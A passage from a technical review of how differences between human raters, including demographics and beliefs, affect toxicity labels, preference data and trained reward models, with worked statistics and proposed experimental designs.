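In the earlier example, raters choose the longer answer 55% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between raters. If 500 of them belong to a group that averages 58%, 500 belong to a group that averages 52%, and each rater makes 67 comparisons, the 6-point gap between the groups is more than eight times its standard error, so chance is not a credible explanation.

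Each group's average is 3 percentage points from the overall average, so group membership accounts for 0.03², or 0.0009, of the rater variance of 0.01. That is 9% of the variation between raters and about 0.4% of the total variation in labels (0.0009/0.2475). If we drew one rater from each group, the one from the 58% group would prefer length more strongly only about 67% of the time.

Papers often report only one of these shares. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) regressed individual annotations on personal characteristics and found that the characteristics explained less than 10% of the variance in many language tasks. That is a share of total variance, and a general tendency of some groups to rate higher can explain at most ρ, the share that lies between raters. If ρ is 0.04, even a perfect description of every rater's general tendency would explain only 4% of total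 variance, while if ρ is 0.30, explaining 10% would account for a third of the variance between raters. To find the share of rater variance that demographics explain, a researcher can fit the multilevel model with and without the demographic terms and see how far τ² falls.

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), a study of sexism labels, found that Black annotators' odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of White annotators, enough to turn a 50% chance into 85%. But differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance, and demographics for only a small share. By the usual formula for logistic models, the tweets had a standard deviation of about 6 on the log-odds scale, compared with a gap of 1.7 between the two groups. The gap would therefore matter mainly for borderline tweets.

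### Group differences in toxicity and safety ratings

The best-known studies of group differences date from 2021 to 2023, and most concern labels for software that flags abusive comments. Their figures are out of date for current preference training, but their designs show what can go wrong in comparing groups of raters.

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced a dataset called POPQUORN. For one of its tasks, 262 people each rated about 50 Reddit comments for offensiveness from 1 to 5. They were recruited to match the US population by sex, age and race. Black participants rated the same comments 0.29 points higher than White participants, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly.

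The regression behind these results allowed for differences between comments but not between raters, so it treated one person's 50 ratings as 50 independent pieces of evidence about that person's group. This makes the conclusions fragile. The coefficient for Black participants, measured against Asian participants, was 4.1 standard errors from zero. If ratings by the same person had a correlation of just 0.07 after accounting for the comments, correcting for the design effect would bring that figure below the usual threshold of 1.96. The coefficient for people aged 60 to 64 would fall below the threshold at a correlation of about 0.18. Neither correlation would be surprising, because a rater's leniency affects all their ratings.

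*Who and What?* reanalysed the data in 2026 with a separate intercept for each rater and found that no demographic characteristic still had a clear effect of its own. Older raters' scores still rose more steeply with the number of hateful words in a comment. The analysis strongly shrank small and uncertain effects toward zero, so modest differences between groups may still exist.

Those differences may also have little to do with offence. Pei and Jurgens found that Black participants rated emails as more polite, too. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) reports that Black annotators gave above-average ratings for offensiveness, politeness and the intimacy of tweets. One explanation is that these annotators tend to choose higher numbers, a habit that would cancel out when a rater chooses between two items.

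A very large sample can make a trivial difference statistically significant. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had three pools of raters label the same 25,500 news comments. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the third identified as neither. Five raters from each pool rated each comment. The third pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times the LGBTQ pool's (p < 0.001), so if the LGBTQ pool called 10% of comments toxic, the third pool would call 9.6% toxic. The difference between the third pool and the African American pool was not significant for toxicity, but it was larger for threats, with an odds ratio of 0.71.

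The pools differed more on single comments than these averages show. On about 12% of comments, a specialised pool's average toxicity rating differed from the comparison pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and it was higher about as often as it was lower. Some of these gaps would arise between any two groups of five people. But the vendor chose the raters who scored best on 50 screening questions with set answers, which may have made the pools more alike than the communities they came from.

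### Combining gender and ethnicity in the DICES data

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García et al., 2023) avoided the main flaw in the POPQUORN regression by including intercepts for both raters and conversations. It analysed 101,286 safety judgements of chatbot conversations by 252 people, including the DICES-350 raters. Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations did. The model estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so than White raters of either gender.

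Some of these combinations include very few raters. The dataset has only 24 raters in the East Asian category, men and women together, and 10 Indigenous raters. Part of the pool was recruited in India, but the models had no term for country, so a difference attributed to South Asian ethnicity may partly be a difference between countries. The paper reports a strong effect of age but is inconsistent about the direction. One passage links greater age to fewer "safe" ratings, while another describes younger raters as more likely to choose "unsafe".

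The paper's fixed effects explained 28% to 30% of the variance in the full data (the R²), but this is not the share due to demographics, because the fixed effects also included the phase of data collection. Phase was related to the largest differences in ratings, and the conversations in the last phase were deliberately more harmful.

Group differences can still be large for a particular item. In one conversation, a user proposes to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agrees. Of the 23 Black raters who judged the conversation, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues chose this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are. But a developer who looked only at each group's average over all conversations would miss this one.

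### Why rater identifiers predict better

Inferring a person's behaviour from their group's average is known as the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether group information improves predictions of individual labels. They trained a model on toxicity labels from 5,002 people, with a separate output layer for each person, then added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people between the groups. For women's labels, the model scored 62.23 out of 100 without gender layers, 62.25 with them and 62.41 with shuffled ones. The differences were not significant for any of the four attributes.

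That experiment tested whether group information helps a model that already accounts for the individual rater. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, also tested demographics alone. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open language model, to predict 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people in five datasets. The model received either the text alone or the text with the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

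When the raters had appeared in training but the texts were new, demographics improved the predictions, but rater identifiers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the identifiers made no substantial difference. For raters absent from training, identifiers couldn't help and demographics barely did. The earlier gain from demographics had been small for raters with common profiles and had come mainly from those whose combination of attributes was unique in the data, because a unique profile worked as an identifier.

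The length example shows how a significant group difference can add nothing to accuracy. With no information about the rater, the best strategy is to always predict the longer answer, which is correct 55% of the time. Knowing the rater's group doesn't change any prediction, because both groups usually choose the longer answer, one 58% of the time and the other 52%. Knowing each rater's own rate would raise accuracy to about 59%, because nearly a third of raters usually choose the shorter answer.

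### Models that report gains from demographics

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, got the opposite result with the Stanford toxicity data. Their model predicted each person's rating on a scale from 0 to 4, with an average error of 0.88 from the text alone. Adding an identifier for the rater raised the error to 0.92. Adding demographics instead lowered it to 0.79, and adding both demographics and answers to a survey about online experiences lowered it to 0.69.

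Much of the conflict comes from how Fleisig and colleagues represented and split the data. They split it by comment, so most people in the test set had probably also appeared in training. Fewer than 9% of the distinct combinations of demographics and survey answers belonged to more than one person, so a full profile was almost a text identifier for that person, which is also a privacy risk. The actual identifiers were numbers, and the model had to learn what each one meant from about 20 labels per person. Fleisig and colleagues suspect that their language model used these numbers poorly. An earlier system, Jury Learning, had an error of 0.81 on the same dataset with demographics alone and 0.61 when identifiers were added.

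Xu, Derricks and colleagues reported newer gains in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (August 2025). Their model, DEM-MoE, sends each input to a few specialised subnetworks, chosen partly by the rater's demographics. On the toxicity data, it had the lowest error of the models tested, whichever demographic attribute the researchers used to group the raters. It also did well on offensiveness and on ratings of doctors' communication, but did worse than a fine-tuned Llama model on chatbot safety.

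DEM-MoE also receives a learned representation of each rater, and in four of the five datasets 85% to 92% of raters appeared in both the training and test data. In the toxicity dataset only 40% did, so the strong result there is the paper's best evidence that demographics helped with unfamiliar raters. However, Jury Learning did much worse on the same data with the same kinds of information about raters. DEM-MoE's advantage over Jury Learning must therefore come from how it uses that information or from its training, and we can't tell from the comparison how much demographics contributed.

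A decisive test would be to train the same architecture with real demographics, with shuffled demographics and with none, then compare the three models on raters absent from training. Until someone runs that test on these newer models, Orlikowski and colleagues' 2025 results are the better guide to what demographics reveal about a new rater.

### Beliefs as predictors

Beliefs about the subject being judged can predict labels much better than demographics do. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people in the United States rate 15 social media posts, then complete questionnaires on seven attitudes. The table shows how strongly some of these attitudes and some demographic characteristics were related to each person's average offensiveness rating for the five anti-Black posts. The shares of variance are calculated from the published correlations (r)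 and standardised differences between groups (d). They overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Characteristic | Reported association | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | r = −0.51 | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | r = 0.45 | 20% |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | r = −0.39 | 16% |
| Conservative politics | r = −0.37 | 14% |
| Gender | d = 0.32 | about 2.5% |
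| Race (Black or White) | d = 0.30 | about 1% |

The figure for race is low partly because only 13% of the participants were Black. With equal numbers of Black and White participants, the same difference would explain about 2% of the variance. A small minority can therefore hold very different views and still account for almost none of the variance in a pool.

The racist beliefs scale may predict the ratings well partly because it measures nearly the same thing. Among other things, it measures whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and one of the posts plays down anti-Black racism. Participants also answered the questionnaires after rating the posts, so the ratings may have influenced their answers. In a second study, with 571 posts and 173 raters, racist beliefs still predicted lower offensiveness ratings for anti-Black posts, while race, gender and politics had no significant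 effect.

The direction of the effect also depended on the text. People who scored high on racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic but more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. If their ratings were averaged over both kinds of post, these raters could look typical. This may be one reason *Who and What?* found no clear general effect of attitudes in the hate speech corpus, although some attitudes did affect ratings of texts with particular features.

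Fleisig and colleagues tested rater characteristics one at a time. The best predictor was whether a rater thought toxic posts were a problem, with an error of 0.87, followed by race at 0.88. Text alone gave an error of 0.88, so neither helped much, and adding gender raised the error to 1.0. Since a model can learn to ignore an irrelevant input, differences of this size may reflect unstable training as much as the value of each characteristic.

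*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) describes each rater's values in ordinary language and finds that these descriptions contain more information about ratings than demographics do. However, a language model writes the descriptions from examples of the rater's judgements, so they are partly a summary of past behaviour. They would help a developer understand existing raters, but not choose among applicants who haven't rated anything.

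It is unclear how far these findings carry over to preference labels. Beliefs about hate speech have an obvious connection to toxicity ratings, but no obvious connection to a preference for long answers or bullet points. Raj found that demographics barely explain how people use the rating scale, but this doesn't show how far the findings carry over.

### Prompting a model to stand in for a group

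If a rater pool lacks members of some group, a developer might ask a language model to rate as a member of that group would. In September 2026, Occhipinti and colleagues tested this with 23 versions of open models, from 4 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model predict ratings with and without a demographic profile in the prompt, then compared the predictions with real annotators' ratings.

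Averaged over all groups, adding a demographic profile to the prompt made little difference to models trained to follow instructions. It brought their ratings slightly closer to those of some groups, such as White annotators, and moved them further from those of others. The worst result was on offensiveness ratings, where asking a model to judge as a Black woman made its ratings less like Black women's than they were when the prompt mentioned no group.

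The models' ratings seem to have exaggerated group differences or shown ones that the annotators' ratings did not. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated offensiveness 0.052 above the overall average, but their profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women rated it only 0.003 above the average, but their profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. For politeness, Asian annotators' ratings were below the average, but their profile raised the models' ratings.

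Profiles helped most of the models that had not been trained to follow instructions, but that is weak evidence that the models captured how the groups differ. On politeness, for example, these models' ratings started too low, and profiles generally raised them. Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction the group actually differed, so developers who want a group's judgements still need to recruit its members.

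### What a demographic table reveals about a pool

Demographics can matter for pool bias even when they are nearly useless for predicting individuals, because individual differences average out and a skewed mix of groups does not. If p_g is group g's share of the pool and q_g its share of the population, then

pool bias = Σ (p_g − q_g) μ_g + Σ p_g (m_g − μ_g)

where μ_g is the average judgement of everyone in the group and m_g is the average among its members in the pool. The left-hand sum is the bias from hiring the wrong mix of groups. The right-hand sum is the bias from hiring unusual members of each group.

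Suppose the group that chooses the longer answer 58% of the time makes up half the population but 80% of the pool. The pool will then choose the longer answer more often than the population would, by 0.3 × 6, or 1.8 percentage points, although the characteristic that separates the groups explains about 0.4% of the variance in labels. A demographic table would show the imbalance, and the developer could correct it by recruiting more people from the other group or giving their labels more weight.

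Balancing the mix of groups in a rater pool does not correct for raters who are unlike the rest of their group. If people who take rating work choose the longer answer 5 percentage points more often than others in their group, a balanced pool still has a bias of 5 points. Xu and colleagues recruited a roughly balanced group on Prolific to rate doctors' communication, but warn that people on the platform tend to be younger, more educated and more used to technology than the general population. To measure this part of the bias, a developer would need to have people recruited in some other way judge the same items.

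A table that lists each characteristic separately can also hide missing combinations. For example, a pool could be half women and half Black but include no Black women.

The table also gives little information about rater variance. In the length example, 91% of the variance between raters lies within the two groups. Two pools of 40 people with identical demographic tables would typically differ by about 2 points in their average taste for length, slightly more than the bias from the unbalanced mix.

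## Testing whether a trained model depends on who its raters were

Differences between raters affect users only if they change how the trained model behaves. Tests for this range from comparing a finished reward model with survey answers, which needs no training, to training dozens of models on different people's labels. Tests that require less training rule out fewer alternative explanations for their results.

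### Comparing reward scores with public opinion

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compares seven open reward models with 60 demographic groups on 493 questions from Pew opinion surveys. Each model scored every possible answer, and a softmax function turned its scores for each question into percentages, as if the model were a population of respondents. Elle then compared these percentages with each group's real answers. For example, if a model gives a question's two options rewards of 1 and 0, the percentages are 73 and 27. A group that split 50–50 is 23 points away, so its alignment with the model on that question is 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match.

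The seven models ranked the 60 groups similarly, with an average correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 among income groups, 0.83 among political parties and 0.05 for US citizenship. The models aligned best with people from the American South with less formal education. Elle ran the models in 2024, so they are much older than the reward models developers use now.

Elle had no data on the raters, so these results don't establish that the raters came from the best-aligned groups, or even shared their views. Part of the similarity may come from the scoring method. A model with no opinions, which gave every option the same reward, would have an alignment of 1 with a group that split 50–50 and only 0.6 with a group that split 90–10, so any two such models would rank the groups identically. Groups with more extreme political ideologies did tend to rank poorly, which fits this explanation.

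Human raters may also have contributed little to some of the models. One of the seven, UltraRM, learned largely from AI-generated feedback. According to *UltraFeedback* (2023), a model trained on that feedback alone beat other open reward models by more than 6% on average.

A reward model's behaviour also depends on the language model it starts from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma, two families of open language models, using identical preference data and settings. They then had the models score single-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama version gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma version to words about relationships, such as "love". With 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed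 early in training and then stopped closing. It took roughly 100,000 preferences to mitigate the gap, and even then one persisted between these models and a model built on Qwen. Two reward models can therefore differ in their values even when the same people supplied the labels. Elle, also an author of this later paper, would have needed rater identifiers to separate the raters' contribution from the starting model's.

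### Predicting the choices of held-out raters

A developer that has rater identifiers can keep some raters' labels out of training and check whether the reward model predicts those labels as well as it predicts everyone else's. For InstructGPT, OpenAI divided its labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time, repeating each run with three random seeds. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the reward models correctly predicted 72.4% (± 0.4) of the preferences of labelers in the training set and 69.6% (± 0.9) of those of held-out labelers.

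The gap of 2.8 points suggests that the models had learned something specific to their raters. However, if the 72.4% includes labels on which the models trained, some of the gap comes from memorisation. A developer could rule this out by holding out prompts as well as raters, and comparing the training raters with the held-out raters on the same new prompts. When Orlikowski and colleagues tested new annotators, the same text could appear in both the training and the test data, so a model could do well by memorising how other people had labelled it.

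The gap can be small even when raters disagree. In the rude email example, 60% of raters always prefer the short reply and 40% always prefer the long one. A reward model that favours the short reply correctly predicts the choices of 60% of the training raters and, if the held-out raters are a random sample of the same pool, about 60% of them too. The gap is therefore about zero despite the disagreement. The test can detect a preference that the model learned from its training raters and that other raters do not share.

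The test also can't detect a bias that the whole pool shares. OpenAI hired a separate group of labelers from the same vendors, without the screening test it had given the first group. These labelers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the training labelers, and they also greatly preferred InstructGPT's answers to the older GPT-3's. This is reassuring about the quality of the answers but is weak evidence about taste, because people with very different tastes can all prefer an answer that follows the instruction to one that ignores it.

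In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) fitted a shared reward function to 140 raters from Community Alignment and tested it on 60 others. On these new raters, it beat the off-the-shelf reward model it started from by 2.9 percentage points. This was almost the same as the 3.0-point improvement in their main experiment, where all the raters had contributed to training.

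### Adding the rater's identifier, or guessing it

A standard reward model never receives the rater's identifier, so it can learn one rater's habits separately from the average only if something in the prompt or the answers identifies that rater. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested for this in three datasets of language questions. They trained BERT, an early language model, with and without the annotator's identifier in the input. They then re-split the data so that five annotators appeared only in the test set, and compared accuracy on this split with accuracy on a random split of the same size. They repeated this with five different sets of annotators.

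| Dataset | Examples | Accuracy without identifier | Accuracy with identifier | Change on unseen annotators (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 52.2% | 56.4% | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 53.6% | 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 82.9% | 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 |

The identifier helped in all three datasets, although the gain in CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12). BERT could also often identify an example's writer. For the five most productive annotators in CommonsenseQA, its F1 scores for this task (where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.76 to 0.91, while in MNLI they were below 0.5.

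A drop in accuracy on unseen annotators could just mean that those people wrote harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of one productive annotator's examples from the test set into training. If the questions were just harder, this should have made little difference. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the annotator's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had lacked information specific to that annotator. In MNLI, accuracy hardly changed, which suggests the questions were harder. A reward-model developer could run the same check by adding a few of a held-out rater's labels to the training data.

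These results are dramatic partly because the annotators wrote the examples. A writer can be identified by vocabulary, sentence length and a habitual way of making answers wrong. A rater who only chooses between two answers provides just one binary choice per pair, and if the developer assigns pairs at random, the text doesn't indicate who will judge it. Where raters write their own prompts, as in PRISM, the text may well identify them, and a reward model could then learn that prompts in a certain style go with certain preferences.

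*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, May 2026) shows that annotators are much easier to identify from many annotations than from one. Four annotators judged how pairs of sentences were related and explained each judgement in writing. A classifier identified the annotator about 57% of the time from one label and its explanation, compared with 25% by guessing, and 96.4% of the time from the average of 50 annotations by the same person.

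Something similar should happen with choices alone, although each choice carries less information. In the earlier example, one rater picks the longer answer 65% of the time and another picks it 45% of the time. Someone guessing which of the two they are looking at can be right 60% of the time after seeing one choice, and about 95% of the time after seeing 67. Picking one rater out of hundreds would be much harder, because many of them have nearly the same rate.

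Chen, Hong and colleagues also used a permutation test that would suit preference labels. They kept the four explanations of each item together and shuffled the annotators' names among them 5,000 times. This breaks any consistent link between a name and a writing habit while leaving the items unchanged. Annotators differed in writing style substantially more under their real names than under the shuffled ones. A developer with several raters' labels for each pair of responses could shuffle the names in the same way and check whether the real raters differ more in how strongly they prefer longer responses. This needs no model training, but it tests only the labels.

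On real preference data, identifiers have so far added very little. Eldagla and colleagues gave each rater u a personal term:

reward for rater u = e(x, y) · V(w + δ_u)

Here e(x, y) is the list of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model uses to represent the prompt and answer, V combines them into a few features, w holds the weights that all raters share, and δ_u is rater u's departure from those weights. Setting every δ_u to zero gives an ordinary model shared by all raters. For 200 Community Alignment raters with a median of 225 pairs each, doing so changed accuracy on new pairs by less than 0.1 percentage points, well within chance variation. Restricting the analysis to raters with at least 250 pairs made no difference. On PRISM, a rater's own reward function also predicted their choices no better than that of another rater chosen at random.

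A result of zero might only mean that the method is weak, so the researchers tested it by planting artificial differences. In a synthetic dataset with strongly opposed users, each user's own reward function beat another user's by 40 percentage points. When they planted a preference in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find large differences from as much data as real raters provide, but the researchers do not rule out smaller ones.

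A test based on accuracy could easily miss weaker differences. Suppose a rater's taste adds 0.4, the standard deviation in the earlier multilevel example, to the log-odds of choosing the longer answer. Knowing this changes the prediction only for pairs in which raters in general slightly favour the shorter answer. In those pairs, accuracy rises from about 45% to 55%. If they make up a tenth of the data, overall accuracy rises by only one point, even when the developer knows the rater's taste exactly. This probably explains why personal terms fail to improve predictions in PRISM even though raters' tastes for length differ reliably.

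*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of personalising predictions, including putting the user's identifier in the prompt. Two of its three datasets used simulated users, so large gains there show that the methods work, but not that real people differ. In the third, five real annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts. Each matched the majority vote 81% to 87% of the time, so personal taste can explain at most 19% of anyone's labels. Inconsistency could account for much of that, since people often contradict themselves.

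### Tracing a reward model's scores to labels

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example had counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied the method to reward models. The influence of a label d is

I(d) = −g_val · H⁻¹ g_d

where g_d is the gradient of the loss on that label (how the loss changes as each parameter changes), g_val is the gradient of the loss on a separate validation set, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive value means that giving the label more weight would make the model worse at predicting the validation set. Calculating H⁻¹ exactly is impractical for a large model, so the researchers approximated it and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

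The choice of validation set determines what the method can find. The test for length bias used a validation set of 2,629 pairs in which the preferred answer was both helpful and short. It was run on 15,000 labels from HH-RLHF, 6.56% of which had been flipped to favour the longer answer. A flipped label had a higher influence score than an unflipped one 80% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For labels flipped to favour flattery or agreement with the user, the figure was 71%. With a validation set from another dataset, the figure for length fell to 62%.

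Min and colleagues also tried the method on the original labels. Human judges disagreed with 47 of the 100 most harmful labels, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. Some of the 47 may reflect differences of taste rather than mistakes by the original raters.

None of this traces a score to a real person. HH-RLHF has no rater identifiers, a limitation that *PEARL* (2026) also notes, and the two labelers whom the paper names, Alice and Bob, are simulated. With identifiers, the extension is simple, because small influences add up:

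influence of rater i = sum of I(d) over all labels d by rater i

Any other single number that depends on the model can also replace the validation loss, such as the average reward gap between longer and shorter answers. With that gap, the sum estimates how far each rater pushed the reward model toward rewarding longer answers more highly.

A rater who gave ten times as many labels as another will tend to have a larger total, so a developer should also look at the average per label. If raters judged different kinds of items, the totals will partly reflect the items. Assigning items to raters at random prevents this. The formula is also designed for tiny changes in weight, and removing all of a busy rater's labels may be a large change. A developer could check the estimates by retraining the model without a few raters, some with high totals and some with low ones. No published study appears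 to have done this with real preference raters.

### Training separate models on random groups of raters

The most direct test is to train models that differ only in who supplied the labels. The developer divides the raters at random into groups, has each group judge the same pairs, and trains one model per group from the same starting point. If the models' behaviour then differs by more than chance would produce, the raters must be the cause.

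Training is itself a source of chance. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward heads (final scoring layers) trained on the same preference data and attached to one frozen language model, which still varied in the rewards they gave. Complete retraining would probably produce more variation, because the ten heads shared everything else. The developer therefore trains each group's model several times with different seeds. If S is the number of seeds,

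variance of the group averages = σ_g² + σ_s² / S

where σ_g² is the variance due to the groups' labels and σ_s² is the variance between seeds within a group.

The following numbers are invented. A developer has 400 raters in 8 groups of 50, and each rater judges 200 pairs, so that every group covers the same 10,000 pairs once. Three seeds per group make 24 models. For each model, the developer measures the percentage of new prompts on which it favours the longer answer. The variance is 4.0 between the groups' averages and 3.0 between seeds. Then

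σ_g² = 4.0 − 3.0/3 = 3.0

which is a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. Hiring a different 50 people would typically move the model's preference for length by about that much.

Eight groups give only a rough estimate. If the seed variance is treated as known, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.9 to 3.9 points. Adding seeds would help little, because it reduces only the 1.0 that the developer subtracts. Adding groups would help more. The developer could use 12 groups of 33 raters with two seeds each and still train 24 models. The smaller groups would also differ more from one another.

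The estimate of 3.0 also includes noise in the labels, because two groups of people with identical tastes would not make identical choices. If ρ is 0.04 and noise passes into the model as readily as taste does, the noise accounts for about 11% of the 3.0 when each rater gives 200 labels, and about 55% when each gives 20. A developer can measure this noise by adapting the permutation test to shuffle the eight labels for each pair among the groups, then training another set of models on the shuffled data. Any variation between these models beyond seed variance must come from noise, because each shuffled group contains labels from all 400 people.

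A product would normally use labels from the whole pool. If rater effects are additive, meaning that each rater shifts the model by a small fixed amount regardless of who else is in the pool, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of raters. For 400 raters it is 3.0/8, or about 0.38, a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Differences in this behaviour between models trained on different pools of 400 would then be hard to notice.

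Additivity can fail when training optimises hard against the reward. Suppose half of all potential raters always prefer the short email reply and half always prefer the long one. Random groups of 50 will typically differ from an even split by 7 percentage points, and pools of 400 by 2.5. With β = 10 in the idealised formula for RLHF, the trained model's chance of giving the short reply has a standard deviation of about 36 points between groups of 50. Additivity would predict 13 points for pools of 400, but the formula gives about 21. Small groups often make the model choose one reply almost every time, so a larger imbalance among the raters has little further effect, and extrapolating from these groups underestimates the variation between larger pools. The average over many prompts may be closer to additive. A developer can check by also training on groups of 25 and 100 to see whether the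 variance halves each time the group size doubles.

Because all the groups come from one pool, the experiment measures the effect of chance in hiring but not pool bias. To measure pool bias, the developer could add a group of raters recruited in a different way and compare its models with the others. Training one model per demographic group also measures a difference between chosen groups, not the variation that comes from hiring. Training only the reward models avoids most of the computation, but leaves open whether the final language models would differ as much.

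No published experiment appears to follow this design exactly. OpenAI's test on InstructGPT's labelers came closest. It used five groups of labelers and three seeds, but any two training sets shared three of their four groups, which would hide much of the difference between raters. OpenAI also reported only the reward models' accuracy, not whether they ranked answers differently.

PRISM lacks the shared prompts that the experiment needs, so *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) could not use it directly. Community Alignment is more promising, since at least ten people judged the answers to each of its shared prompts. A researcher could divide those raters into five random groups, each with about two judgements per prompt. That is too few to train a reward model from scratch, but it may be enough to fine-tune an existing one and compare the results across groups.

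## How far rater identity changes fine-tuned outputs

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on the ratings of chosen demographic groups and found differences of 3 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. Those differences may be real, but the study can't show that they would recur with other raters from the same groups. Nobody appears to have compared models trained on random groups of raters.

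### Group differences in the ratings

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses, drawn at random from a pool of 1,761, for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. An uncensored language model had written the responses to prompts about gender. It was sometimes instructed, for example, to answer like a believer in patriarchy. About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

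The researchers analysed the 27,375 ratings with an ordinal multilevel model that included an intercept for each participant. They report that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants. These percentages are changes in odds, which the researchers calculated after merging the five rating categories into disagree, neutral and agree. The odds ratio for men was 0.821, so if women agreed 50% of the time that a response was toxic, men would agree about 45% of the time. For Black participants it was 1.436, so they would agree about 59% of the time that a response was emotionally aware if White participants agreed 50% of the time.

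Conservatives rated emotional awareness 27.1% higher than liberals did, which would turn 50% into 56%. The abstract mistakenly gives 27.9%, which is the figure for sensitivity.

The model has 14 coefficients for each quality, or 70 in all. Three or four would have p-values below 0.05 by chance, and seven did. The strongest results would probably remain significant after a correction for multiple testing, but the difference between conservatives and liberals on emotional awareness (p = 0.01) would not.

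### Seven models trained on matched groups

Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using direct preference optimization (DPO). For each comparison, they trained one copy of a model on one group's ratings and another on an equal number from the other group. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the outputs for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked each as emotionally aware or not. The table shows the differences averaged over the seven models, alongside the effects of some technical choices.

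| Comparison | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Female raters vs male raters | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberal raters vs conservative raters | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White raters vs Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Five-point scale vs two-point scale | Toxicity | −0.044 |
| Keeping all ratings vs majority vote | Toxicity | −0.084 |
| Fine-tuned on all toxicity ratings vs original model | Toxicity | −0.242 |
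| Fine-tuned on all emotional awareness ratings vs original model | Emotional awareness | +0.083 |

The gender difference is about 14% of fine-tuning's total effect on toxicity, and less than half the difference between keeping all ratings and taking a majority vote. The other two group differences concern emotional awareness, and they are more than half of the 0.083 that fine-tuning on everyone's ratings added. How much the raters' group mattered therefore depends on the behaviour.

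The differences in the ratings don't explain the differences between the models in any simple way. DPO learns which of two responses people rated higher, so a general difference in severity between men and women would cancel out. For the trained models to differ, the groups must disagree about which responses are worse, or one group must give noisier ratings. Noise is not a general explanation. Liberals' toxicity ratings agreed with one another more than conservatives' did (a Krippendorff's α of 0.39 against 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement), but agreement was identical among men and women, and lower among White raters than Black raters.

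### Would other raters produce the same differences?

The p-values for the three group differences range from 0.001 to 0.010. Ali and colleagues calculated them by pooling results across the seven models, each of which learned from the same two sets of ratings. The difference measured in model a is therefore

D_a = G + S + A_a

where G is the difference that the two populations of raters would produce, S is the accident of which raters and responses ended up in the two training sets, and A_a is everything specific to that model. Averaging over seven models shrinks the variation from A_a but leaves S untouched:

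variance of the pooled difference = σ_S² + σ_A²/7

The reported intervals cover only the second term. They indicate whether an eighth model trained on the same data would show a similar difference, but not whether new raters would produce it.

S could be large. Only 138 participants were Black, so they gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. If the White training set was the same size, each set covered only about a third of the 1,761 responses, and the two sets mostly covered different responses. The raters' countries may also differ between the sets. If most of the Black participants lived in the United States while many of the White participants were German, part of the difference could reflect nationality or the translation.

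The p-values imply standard errors of roughly 0.011 for gender, 0.014 for ethnicity and 0.019 for politics. An additional standard deviation of 0.014 to 0.019 from S would raise all three p-values above 0.05. Nobody knows how large σ_S is in this study, but the researchers could have estimated it by training the same models on random groups of raters of the same size.

### What the AI judge adds

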